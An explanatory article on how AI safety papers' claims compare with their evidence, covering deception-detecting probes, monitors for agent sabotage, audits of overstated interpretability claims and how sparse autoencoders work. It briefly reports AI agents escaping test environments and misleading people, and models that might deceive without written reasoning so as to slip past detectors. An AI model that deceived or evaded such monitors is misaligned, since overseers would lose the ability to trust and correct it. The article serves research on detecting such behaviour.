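# Comparing what alignment papers claim for safety with what their experiments show

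## What is a safety claim in a research paper, and what would support it?

AI safety papers often contain a safety claim, which is a statement that the result reduces, or will help reduce, harm from AI systems. The harm may come from people who misuse a system or from a system that acts against its developers' intentions. The experiments usually measure something narrower, such as the share of test questions that a model refuses to answer. Whether the claim follows from the measurement depends on how strong the claim is and how many unproven steps lie between the two. Those steps are easy to see in interpretability, machine unlearning and adversarial robustness.

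Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, as reverse engineering a neural network into algorithms humans can understand. A simpler tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false, from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The experiment then measures how well the probe sorts labelled examples.

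Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Safety researchers often use the term loosely, for suppressing dangerous knowledge such as how to make a virus more harmful. They typically test the altered model with exam questions, checking that its score has dropped on the dangerous subject but not on others.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. A familiar example of such an input is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers measure robustness by running a set of attacks and counting how many succeed.

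### Where the claims appear

Most safety claims appear in the part of a paper that explains why the work matters, usually the abstract and introduction. Others appear in the discussion of the results or in an impact statement, a passage on the work's expected effects on society. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required an impact statement in every 2026 paper, but it also supplied a stock sentence for authors with nothing particular to report, which says that their work may have many consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, requires no separate section and lets authors discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper.

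Impact statements tend to emphasize positive effects. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyzed statements in NeurIPS papers and found that they discussed positive effects more than negative ones, with safety and robustness among the recurring themes. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) covered 91 papers on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 88 had an impact statement, and about half of the statements (45) discussed at least one negative effect on society.

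### Three strengths of claim

Bereska and Gavves open their abstract by calling an understanding of AI systems' inner workings "critical for ensuring value alignment and safety", and end it by saying that mechanistic interpretability "could help prevent catastrophic outcomes". The first is a claim about a problem, and the second is about a method's promise. Neither is the much stronger claim that a particular method makes models safer, and each of the three needs its own evidence.

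"This problem matters for safety" is a claim about the world. Support for it can come from incidents, forecasts, or an argument that some serious harm depends on the problem. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), a paper on probes for deception, begins with recent cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments, broke into outside systems and tried to mislead people. Those cases are good evidence that deception deserves study, and would be just as good if the probes had failed.

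To support the claim "this method could help", a paper needs a result showing that the method does part of the job, and a theory of impact, which is the series of steps by which that result would make AI safer. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda collected 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. With so many possibilities, "interpretability could help" is nearly uninformative until an author specifies one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes a questionnaire in which authors describe how they intend their work to reduce existential risk, which hazards or failures it affects, and a future scenario in which it would prevent a large loss of life. A completed questionnaire is no evidence that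 the theory of impact is correct, but it gives other people specific steps to test.

In the checklist it attaches to every submission, NeurIPS tells authors to match their claims to their results. It permits aspirational goals as motivation "as long as it is clear that these goals are not attained".

"This method makes models safer" is a causal claim that people who use the method suffer or cause less harm than they would with whatever they would have used instead. Supporting it requires a comparison, under realistic conditions, that measures either the harm itself or something known to be connected to it. The claim also needs a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and with what access, effort and aim. Without one, "safer" has no definite meaning, because a filter that stops a casual user at a chat window may do nothing against a group that has downloaded the model and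 can retrain it.

### From a measured result to a safety benefit

Experiments rarely measure harm directly. They use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests that yield a comparable score) and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. They note that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm the model does. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful content was nearly three times as common as self-harm content in a large record of real conversations, and once the researchers accounted for this, the estimated exposure to hateful content was about six times as high.

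A test can also fail to measure the property it is named after. How well it measures that property is called its construct validity. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) explains that the "construct" is the attribute behind the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

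It is hard to show that a deception detector works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Models seldom do this on request, so researchers often give them a role to play. In one standard test item, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance the test was designed to elicit, but added stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. A detector that fires here may be responding to deception or to fiction. Smith and colleagues do not conclude that such detectors fail on real deception, but argue that nobody can tell without examples that people can confidently label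 as deceptive or not.

A safety claim needs four more steps after a valid test. One is to show that the result holds outside the test set, and results for lie-detecting probes often have not held up. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer and a randomly chosen false one in the right order; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the true answers were given under a neutral instruction and the false ones under the character's instruction, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instruction alone was enough to tell the answers apart. When both answers were given under the same character's instruction, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, while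 two others barely changed. Further tests suggested that many of the probes were tracking whether the model had obeyed its instructions, which in their training data went along with telling the truth. The team then trained a new probe on examples where the true answer breaks an instruction, and it scored 0.98 in both versions of the test. This fixed the problem, at least for the confusions the team had thought to look for.

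Comparing a new method with a baseline, a simpler or cheaper method, also helps support a safety claim. NeurIPS reviewing guidance for application-minded papers recommends comparison with standard machine-learning methods and with whatever people already use outside machine learning. For a probe, the obvious baseline is a second language model that reads the transcript and looks for misbehavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran that comparison on simulated sabotage by AI agents, and their best probes slightly outperformed the language models at a small fraction of the cost. They did not show those models the agent's private reasoning, where a plan to cheat may be written out, so the result doesn't establish how probes compare with the strongest monitors available today.

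Attackers change tactics when they learn of a defence, but test sets stay fixed. Adaptive evaluation addresses this by testing the defence against an opponent who knows it and adjusts to it. With deception, the opponent may be the model itself. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception seen so far relies on reasoning that the model writes out, and that more capable models may learn to deceive without writing it out. A detector validated on today's models could therefore fail on future ones. The threat model matters too, because the best probe may depend on the kind of deception. In the experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), picking a single best probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the starting point, whereas picking the best probe for each kind, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108.

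In the last step, the result changes a decision someone makes. In the training scheme of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a flag from a lie detector sends a model's answer to a more discerning and more expensive reviewer, whose preference is then used to train the model. A missed lie goes to a cheaper reviewer who usually prefers the deceptive answer, and a false alarm wastes the expensive reviewer's effort. One can therefore estimate the consequences of both kinds of error. Even a very accurate detector has no effect on safety if nobody reads its flags.

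### An invented example: the lie-detecting probe

Suppose a team trains a probe to detect deception and tests it on 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts. The probe flags 900 of the deceptive ones and 10 of the honest ones. The paper correctly reports that the probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts with a 1% false alarm rate. On this test set, 900 of the 910 flagged transcripts are deceptive, or about 99%.

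A company now runs the probe on a million transcripts from ordinary use, of which 100 are deceptive. If both rates carry over exactly, the probe catches 90 of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

Nothing about the probe has changed between the two settings. What has changed is the base rate, the share of transcripts that are deceptive, which was one half in the test and is one in 10,000 in use. Writing *p* for the base rate, *r* for the share of deceptive transcripts caught and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

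*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags unless *f* is tiny as well. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) contains the same calculation for defences against fraudulent calls. With 90% caught, 1% false alarms and a base rate of 1%, 47.6% of flags are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, the defence needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to do about as well. The invented probe, with a base rate of one in 10,000, would need a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the base rate.

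The invented probe is good by current standards. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a real probe that looked for falsification in the records of AI agents at work and had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

The invented probe could still be useful. A reviewer who reads all 10,089 flagged transcripts finds 90 lies, while the same number picked at random would contain about one. At five minutes each, this takes about 840 hours, which may be worthwhile if a single lie could conceal sabotage, but not if the lies are trivial. The probe would be a poor basis for shutting an agent down automatically, since more than 99 in 100 shutdowns would be mistakes. The workload is also uncertain, because ten false alarms among 1,000 honest transcripts are compatible with a true rate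 anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the company should expect between 5,000 and 18,000 false alarms.

| Claim a paper might make | Does the invented result support it? |
|---|---|
| Deception by AI models is a serious problem | No. That takes evidence about how models behave, and the probe's accuracy has no bearing on it. |
| The model's activations separate lies from honest answers in this test set | Yes. |
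| The probe could help reviewers find lies | Yes, if both rates hold in real use and no cheaper method does as well. |
| A flagged transcript is deceptive | No. At this base rate fewer than one flag in 100 is right. |
| An unflagged transcript is honest | Nearly always, but mostly because lies are rare: 99.99% of transcripts were honest before anyone ran the probe. |
| The probe detects deception in general | No. The test covers the kinds of lie in its data, from one model that was not trying to evade the probe. |
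| The probe makes models safer | No. Nobody has yet done anything differently because of it. |

To support the claim in the bottom row, the team would need a different experiment. The team could run the same agents on the same work with and without the probe, give reviewers equal hours in both conditions, include agents trained to evade the probe, and count the harmful actions that were not stopped.

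## How far does the wording of papers exceed their evidence?

In a small 2026 audit of 50 interpretability papers, roughly half of the claims used language stronger than the experiments supported. Two other small audits from that year examined whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims and whether alignment papers follow practices such as independent checking. All three deal mainly with scientific claims and research practice. None compares a paper's safety claims with its results, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety claims.

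### Causal words and causal evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is mainly an argument about method, with an audit of 50 papers in an appendix. The audit compares the papers' claims with the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts causal statements into three levels, called rungs.

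| Rung | Question | Typical method | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A go along with B? | Training a probe on a model's activations | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Replacing or removing activations and watching the output | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Testing whether a component is necessary, or whether an explanation is the only one | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

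A researcher who finds that certain activations predict when a chatbot will refuse a harmful request has evidence on rung 1. If altering those activations makes the model refuse more often, the evidence reaches rung 2. Neither result shows that a given change would have stopped a particular successful jailbreak, which is a claim on rung 3. Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Activations can predict refusal without causing it, for instance when an earlier layer of the network causes both.

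For each claim, the team assigned one rung to the method and one to the wording, and computed

gap score = max(0, claim rung − method rung).

Suppose a team trains a probe that can tell from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The probe is right 85% of the time, and the team writes that the model "encodes" plurality. A probe is a rung 1 method and "encodes" is a rung 3 word, so the claim scores 2. The probe shows that the information is present, but many probes could reach the same accuracy by picking up different patterns, and the model may use none of them when it produces text. If the team altered the pattern its probe picked up and the model's grammar changed, that would be rung 2 evidence and the claim would score 1. If the team instead wrote that plurality "is decodable from" the activations, the claim would score 0 with no further experiment.

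Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from papers dated 2021 to 2026, chosen to cover the field's main methods rather than drawn at random. Of the 185 claims they could score, they rated 99 (53.5%) as worded more strongly than the evidence supported, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The 95% interval, which allows for the tendency of claims from the same paper to resemble each other, is about 44% to 63%. In a typical one-rung gap, a team swapped activations between two runs of a model, saw the output change, and wrote that a component "performs" the task.

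Claims scored above zero about as often in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the strong wording. The type of paper mattered more. On average, 64% of claims scored above zero in the 16 papers that searched for circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task), compared with 35% in the seven applied papers. The comparison is rough with so few applied papers, but a plausible reason for the difference is that applied researchers tend to describe how well a tool works, which needs no claim about what the model is doing inside. The team singles out a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes in a production system as an example of wording that matches the evidence. It calls probes potentially "promising" and reports where they fail to generalize.

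The same example shows that a phrase with a low score can still make a strong safety claim. The team put "successful deployment" on rung 1, as a statement about how a system performed. The ladder ranks statements about causes inside a model and has no rung for whether the deployment made anyone safer.

#### How much depends on the coding

Some of the 99 gaps may be matters of convention. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", and write "the circuit" to mean the circuit they found, without implying it is the only one. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose score rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. Their codebook puts "encodes", the most common of these words, on rung 3, but their checklist for authors in the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The plurality probe would score 0 under the checklist.

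Joshi and colleagues also deliberately ignored caution when they scored claims, to measure what a hurried reader or a policymaker might take away. "May encode" gets the same score as "encodes", and an author who writes "the circuit" in the abstract gets no credit for admitting later that other circuits may exist. Explicit hedges seem to have been rare anyway, since the annotator's notes mention one for only three of the 99 claims.

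The formula turns negative differences into zeros, so it hides any claims that were weaker than the method could support. The averages in the appendix give a rough estimate of this understatement. The average claim rung minus the average method rung is the net overstatement, and the average gap score minus the net overstatement is the average understatement. By this measure, interpretability researchers seldom understate their results. When seven language models coded the claims in a consistency check, average understatement was about 0.04 rungs per claim or less for six of them and about 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Average overstatement ranged from 0.42 to 0.82.

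The use of language models as coders is the audit's main weakness. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, produced the headline figures with some human oversight. The seven models, Opus among them, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. The team summarized their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, *D*ₑ:

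α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Before seeing the data, Joshi and colleagues set a target of 0.6 for both rungs. The models reached 0.66 on the method rung but only 0.56 on the claim rung and the gap score. This means they disagreed about the gap score 44% as much as random coders would have.

Because of that disagreement, the coding suggests only a rough range: between a third and two thirds of the claims in these papers use causal language stronger than the method supports. DeepSeek V3 found such a gap in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%, a spread considerably wider than the interval around the headline figure. Even Opus found a gap in only 41.9% when it worked from the fixed prompt. Closer agreement would not have shown that the coding was right, because all the models were trained on the interpretability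 literature and may share its habits. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where in the paper the claim appeared. They also reviewed the coding of about 25 calibration claims.

Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable, and one of their own calibration examples supports this. In a paper they leave unnamed, researchers wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Their method alone could not justify that claim, yet several other groups replicated the findings. Joshi and colleagues also looked for replications of the other claims, but they do not report in the appendix whether high-scoring claims replicate less often. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether strong wording is a sign of weak results or just a habit.

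### Unstated assumptions

A causal claim can rest on the right kind of experiment and still be wrong, because every causal conclusion depends on conditions that the data alone do not establish. Economists call these identification assumptions. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher may conclude that the patched component normally carries the relevant information. That conclusion assumes that the patch did not activate a different pathway that is usually dormant.

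Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They cite cases where an unstated assumption later proved doubtful. In one case, researchers using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activity into many separate features, had often treated those features as the model's own basic units. In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the features depend on the autoencoder's size, they are hard to regard as the model's own.

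To show that the problem is widespread, one coder examined ten interpretability papers, including some of the best known, on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A. What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | Explicit, with its basis stated: 0. Explicit, without a basis: 2. Implicit: 8. Association only: 0. |
| B. Does the main text state identification assumptions? | In a dedicated section: 0. Partly: 6. Not at all: 4. |
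| C. Do the authors report a test that could prove the claim wrong? | Yes: 0. Only an analysis of how sensitive the result is: 3. No: 7. |
| D. Do the authors offer a validation score in place of an assumption? | Yes: 5. Partly: 3. No: 2. |

Dimension D is central to the argument. A paper may report, for instance, that the circuit it found reproduces most of the model's behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. This check is useful, but a different circuit might score just as well, so the score alone cannot show that the model normally relies on this one. The two papers that distinguished whether a circuit can reproduce the behaviour from whether the model relies on it were both written to expose flaws in validation methods.

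None of the ten papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions (dimension B), but interpretability researchers had no reason to include one, since it is a convention that Lin and Liu want to import from economics. Six of the papers did discuss some of their assumptions. The four that stated none are better evidence for Lin and Liu's complaint, though Lin and Liu picked the sample by hand and say that it cannot show how common the problem is.

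Lin and Liu also describe some of the papers wrongly. They write that Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of sparse autoencoders attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but the study used a much smaller model with a single transformer layer. They also say that Wang and colleagues, in a 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small works out which name should complete a sentence, patched ten attention heads and never considered parallel routes. The circuit in that study has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested whether it was complete, reported that gaps remained, and described "backup" heads that take over when the main ones are disabled. The first mistake hardly affects the coding, but the second makes the "no" on dimension C look too harsh.

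Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and report that none of the 30 contains a dedicated section. The coders could not have known this, because they had only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the extension covers only what readers see first, but still call this count of zero a robust structural finding. It shows only that none of the 30 abstracts pointed to such a section. The problem also affects dimension D, since an author who gives a validation score in the abstract may explain the assumptions behind it later in the paper.

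The two coders often disagreed. A common measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would happen by chance. If *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper states its assumptions. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about four papers in ten, so kappa was only 0.26. Kappa was higher for the type of claim (0.56), tests that could prove the claim wrong (0.52) and the use of validation scores (0.43). Depending on how the disagreements about validation scores are settled, the number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption ranges from 19 of the 30, if they are settled in the authors' favour, to 26, if they are settled against them. When another coder repeated the work on stated assumptions, agreement with the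 settled labels was barely above chance (kappa 0.08).

Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. That may be part of the explanation, but a vague rubric would produce the same disagreement, and so would asking people to judge a paper's assumptions from its abstract. A second reading of the full texts could distinguish between these explanations.

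Published criticism may change how people write papers. Under the lenient rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders offered a validation score in place of an assumption, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier papers that had warned about misleading results from patching. The numbers are very small and come from abstracts, so this explanation is tentative but worth investigating.

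### Independent checks and stated limits

Both of those audits cover a single field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also covers other kinds of alignment work, and it examines research practices instead of individual sentences. Navaie preregistered the study, publicly recording the sampling and coding rules in advance. The plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders. So far Navaie has reported a pilot of ten papers, coded alone: four on training models from human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

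| Practice | Share of the ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 10% | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0% | 0–28% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk in substance | 90% | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

Navaie considers the zero for independent verification the most important result, and argues that even the upper end of the interval shows the practice cannot be common. To count, a paper had to cite an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own central claim. But a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, because other teams usually learn of a result when it comes out and publish their replications later. Even if every alignment result were replicated within a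 year, most papers would still score zero on this measure.

Outside audits and red-team studies are different because authors can arrange them before publication, so the zero is some evidence that authors seldom do, at least among these ten papers. Finding out how often alignment results survive independent checking would require searching the work that followed each paper. Joshi and colleagues did this for the interpretability claims they studied, using later citations, software issue trackers and the original authors' retrospectives. The interval accounts for chance in which ten papers were drawn, but not for a measure that misses most replications.

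Nine of the ten papers (90%) discussed their limitations beyond boilerplate. Navaie calls this a deliberately low bar, and meeting it does not show that the authors identified the right limitations. Still, a strong sentence in an abstract may be a poor guide to what the authors acknowledge in the rest of the paper. Scoring sentences one at a time will therefore tend to make papers look more careless than they are. But an audit that accepts any limitations section will miss how a bold abstract affects people who read nothing else.

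Of the ten papers, only the four on red-teaming, safety evaluation and robustness reported worst-case testing. This is partly a matter of definition, since red-teaming and robustness papers are about attacking systems.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against eight principles of good practice, giving 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for met. The papers included OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with feedback from AI according to written principles. One principle, "evidence-proportional claims", concerns whether wording matches evidence, but the coders judged it by looking for clear metrics, suitable baselines and at least one robustness check. They did not compare particular sentences with particular results. All four groups of papers averaged exactly 1 on this principle, so the scores do not show which kinds of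 work better match their claims to their evidence.

A second coder scored three of the eight papers on all eight principles, and the two coders agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. Weighted kappa, with a two-point difference counted four times as heavily as a one-point difference, was 0.79. This looks much better than the agreement in Lin and Liu's audit, but part of it may come from pooling the principles. Two of the eight principles always scored 0, and another two averaged 1 in every group of papers. Coders who expected the usual score for each principle would often agree on these four without distinguishing one paper from another. A separate kappa for each principle would show whether the coders could tell papers apart, but three papers are far too few to calculate one. Navaie presents the exercise only as a sign that the rubric is usable, and the data support about that much.

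Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the table of results gives 0 for red-teaming and safety evaluation, 0.75 for the papers on human feedback, and 1.00 for both interpretability and robustness. The conclusion may still be roughly right, because under the codebook a paper can score 1 for strong internal checks with no outside replication. But this also means that the scores do not measure the absence of outside checks, although the sentence implies that they do.

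### Conclusions about "AI" from tests of older models

A much larger audit covers a different kind of overreach, in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mainly on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The papers clearly lag behind the best models, but the size of the gap is uncertain because few papers give a test date. For the rest, the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. Changing the assumed delay from zero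 to a year moves the overall median from 14.84 points to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The wording of the abstracts is more relevant to safety claims. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about AI or language models as a class. Such conclusions can overstate or understate what current systems can do. For example, "AI cannot diagnose this disease" may understate it if the researchers tested an old system. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in the strength of the models used by papers with negative and positive conclusions. The papers they studied are about capability in applied fields, so the rates do not carry over to safety research. Safety research might still be able to use their method, because they had people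 code 231 papers and used the results to correct the errors of the language model that coded the rest.

### How a direct audit could work

The audits above do not compare a paper's claims about reducing harm with how much of those claims its experiments tested, which is the comparison a reader of safety research would most want. Joshi and colleagues coded empirical claims about models, Lin and Liu coded causal claims and assumptions, and Navaie coded research practices.

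Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety research. They mainly tested whether the field neglects harm to Black people, and found that only eight of the safety papers mentioned race. They also recorded what kind of evidence the papers relied on. Automated metrics featured in 94% of the safety papers, while 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. This suggests that most safety research measures models and leaves readers to infer the effect on people. But Silva and Oduro worked from titles and abstracts, and did not check whether each paper's claims went further than its metrics. Their figures therefore don't show how many papers exaggerate, since a paper can report an automated score and claim nothing more.

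Existing tools could do part of this comparison. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, finds the relevant evidence in the body, and rates the overstatement from 0 to 1. They applied it to 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. On a sample of 30 claims, the ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human experts, with an alpha of 0.62. The system has a serious limitation for safety claims, because it discards sentences that only give background. It would probably discard "Deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe, so we need ways to detect it" before scoring it.

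*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) contains a set of labels that would suit safety claims better than a single rating of exaggeration from 1 to 10, which a prompt from *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) uses. A language model compares each claim with a sheet of evidence from the same paper and marks it as supported, overstated, contradicted or a matter of interpretation. The last label is for claims about meaning or importance that the results neither confirm nor refute. The instructions also forbid the model to count the authors' own opinion of their results as evidence. Both features matter because experiments do not address many safety claims at all. A single rating would mix these untested claims with claims that the results contradict.

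A direct audit could begin with a random sample of papers on interpretability, unlearning and robustness. The sample should include papers that make no safety claim, so that the audit can measure how common such claims are. Coders would collect every safety claim from the abstract, introduction, discussion and impact statement, and rate each claim about a method on a short scale. Other coders would rate the experiments on a matching scale.

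| Level | What the authors claim | What the experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The method achieves a result on a test. | A score on a proxy, with nothing to show that it does part of the job of reducing the harm |
| 2 | The method could help reduce a particular harm. | Success at part of that job, under conditions like those of real use |
| 3 | The method makes models safer. | Less harm, or less of something known to be connected to it, than with the alternative people would have used |

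The two groups should work separately, because someone who has just read that a method will prevent disasters may judge the experiments more generously, or more harshly, than someone who has seen only the methods and results. The people coding the evidence would need to know which harm the paper addresses, but not what it claims. They need to know the harm because the same experiment can be strong evidence about one harm and irrelevant to another. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a precedent from research on science news, a dataset with separate labels for the strength of the claim in a press release and in the abstract of the paper it covers. The difference between the two labels measures exaggeration.

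The score would again be the claim level minus the evidence level, but negative values would be kept. Suppose the team behind the invented lie-detecting probe had tested it only on role-played lies. They would score 3 − 1 = 2 if they wrote that it makes models safer, 1 if they wrote that it could help reviewers catch sabotage, and 0 if they reported only its accuracy on the test set. A team that ran a field trial and found that reviewers with the probe stopped more harmful actions, but reported only the probe's accuracy, would score 1 − 3 = −2. If negative scores were set to zero, that team would get the same score as one whose modest claim matched a modest experiment.

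Claims that a problem is important need different treatment, because counting each one as a gap would make almost any introduction look dishonest. Coders could record whether the paper supports such a claim with outside evidence. They could also mark goals that the paper plainly describes as not yet reached, and note any later passage that qualifies a strong claim. They could then report one rate for abstracts as written and another for whole papers, whereas Joshi and colleagues could report only a rate for abstracts.

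The sample would have to be much larger than those in the existing audits. If about half of papers overstate their safety claims, a random sample of 10 gives a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way, and a sample of 100 gives about 10 points. Comparing interpretability, unlearning and robustness, with a 10-point margin for each, would take about 300 papers. Two people with no stake in the result should read each paper in full. Lin and Liu, and Navaie, coded some or all of the papers in their samples themselves while also proposing reforms that the results would support. Agreement between the two readers should be reported separately for claims and for evidence, because the models in the audit by Joshi and colleagues agreed more about methods than about wording.

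Language models could then extend the coding to thousands of papers, provided that someone corrects for their mistakes. Suppose a model flags a share *q* of papers as overstated. If the human-coded papers show that it catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true rate is approximately

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If a model flags 40% of papers, and it catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, the true rate would be about 33%. This correction works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new papers as on the ones people checked, so the checked papers should come from the same fields and years as the new ones.

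The hardest part would be showing that the score measures more than writing style, since coders might agree perfectly and still be measuring only that. The audit could follow each paper for several years and record whether other teams reproduced the result, whether it held up against attackers who adapted to it, and whether anyone used the method. If papers with high scores did worse in later tests, readers would have reason to discount strong wording. Otherwise, the gap between wording and evidence would be mainly a problem of communication, as it was for the paper on the reverse-engineered algorithm, which claimed too much but reported findings that other groups replicated.

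## Do interpretability papers test the safety uses they name?

Early papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) named safety uses, such as detecting when a model is lying, that their experiments did not test. When other researchers later ran those tests, SAEs usually performed worse than simpler tools if people already knew what they were looking for, but did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The safety uses with the best evidence so far mostly rely on probes and steering vectors, which take less compute. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers add or subtract to change its behavior.

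### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers and updates the list at every layer. Researchers long assumed that a single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model packs more concepts into the list than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Training an SAE takes four steps.

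1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Call the list for one token **x**.
2. Compute a strength for every entry, or feature, in the dictionary: *f*ᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ). Negative values become zero, so a feature can be completely off.
3. Rebuild the activations from the features that are on: **x̂** = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ, where **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i* and **c** is a constant.
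4. Adjust **w**, *b*, **d** and **c** to reduce the loss, and repeat with more text.

The loss is

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

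Neither term rewards features that people can understand or that the model uses. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can then fix the feature at a high or low value while the model runs and see whether the model's output changes as the name suggests.

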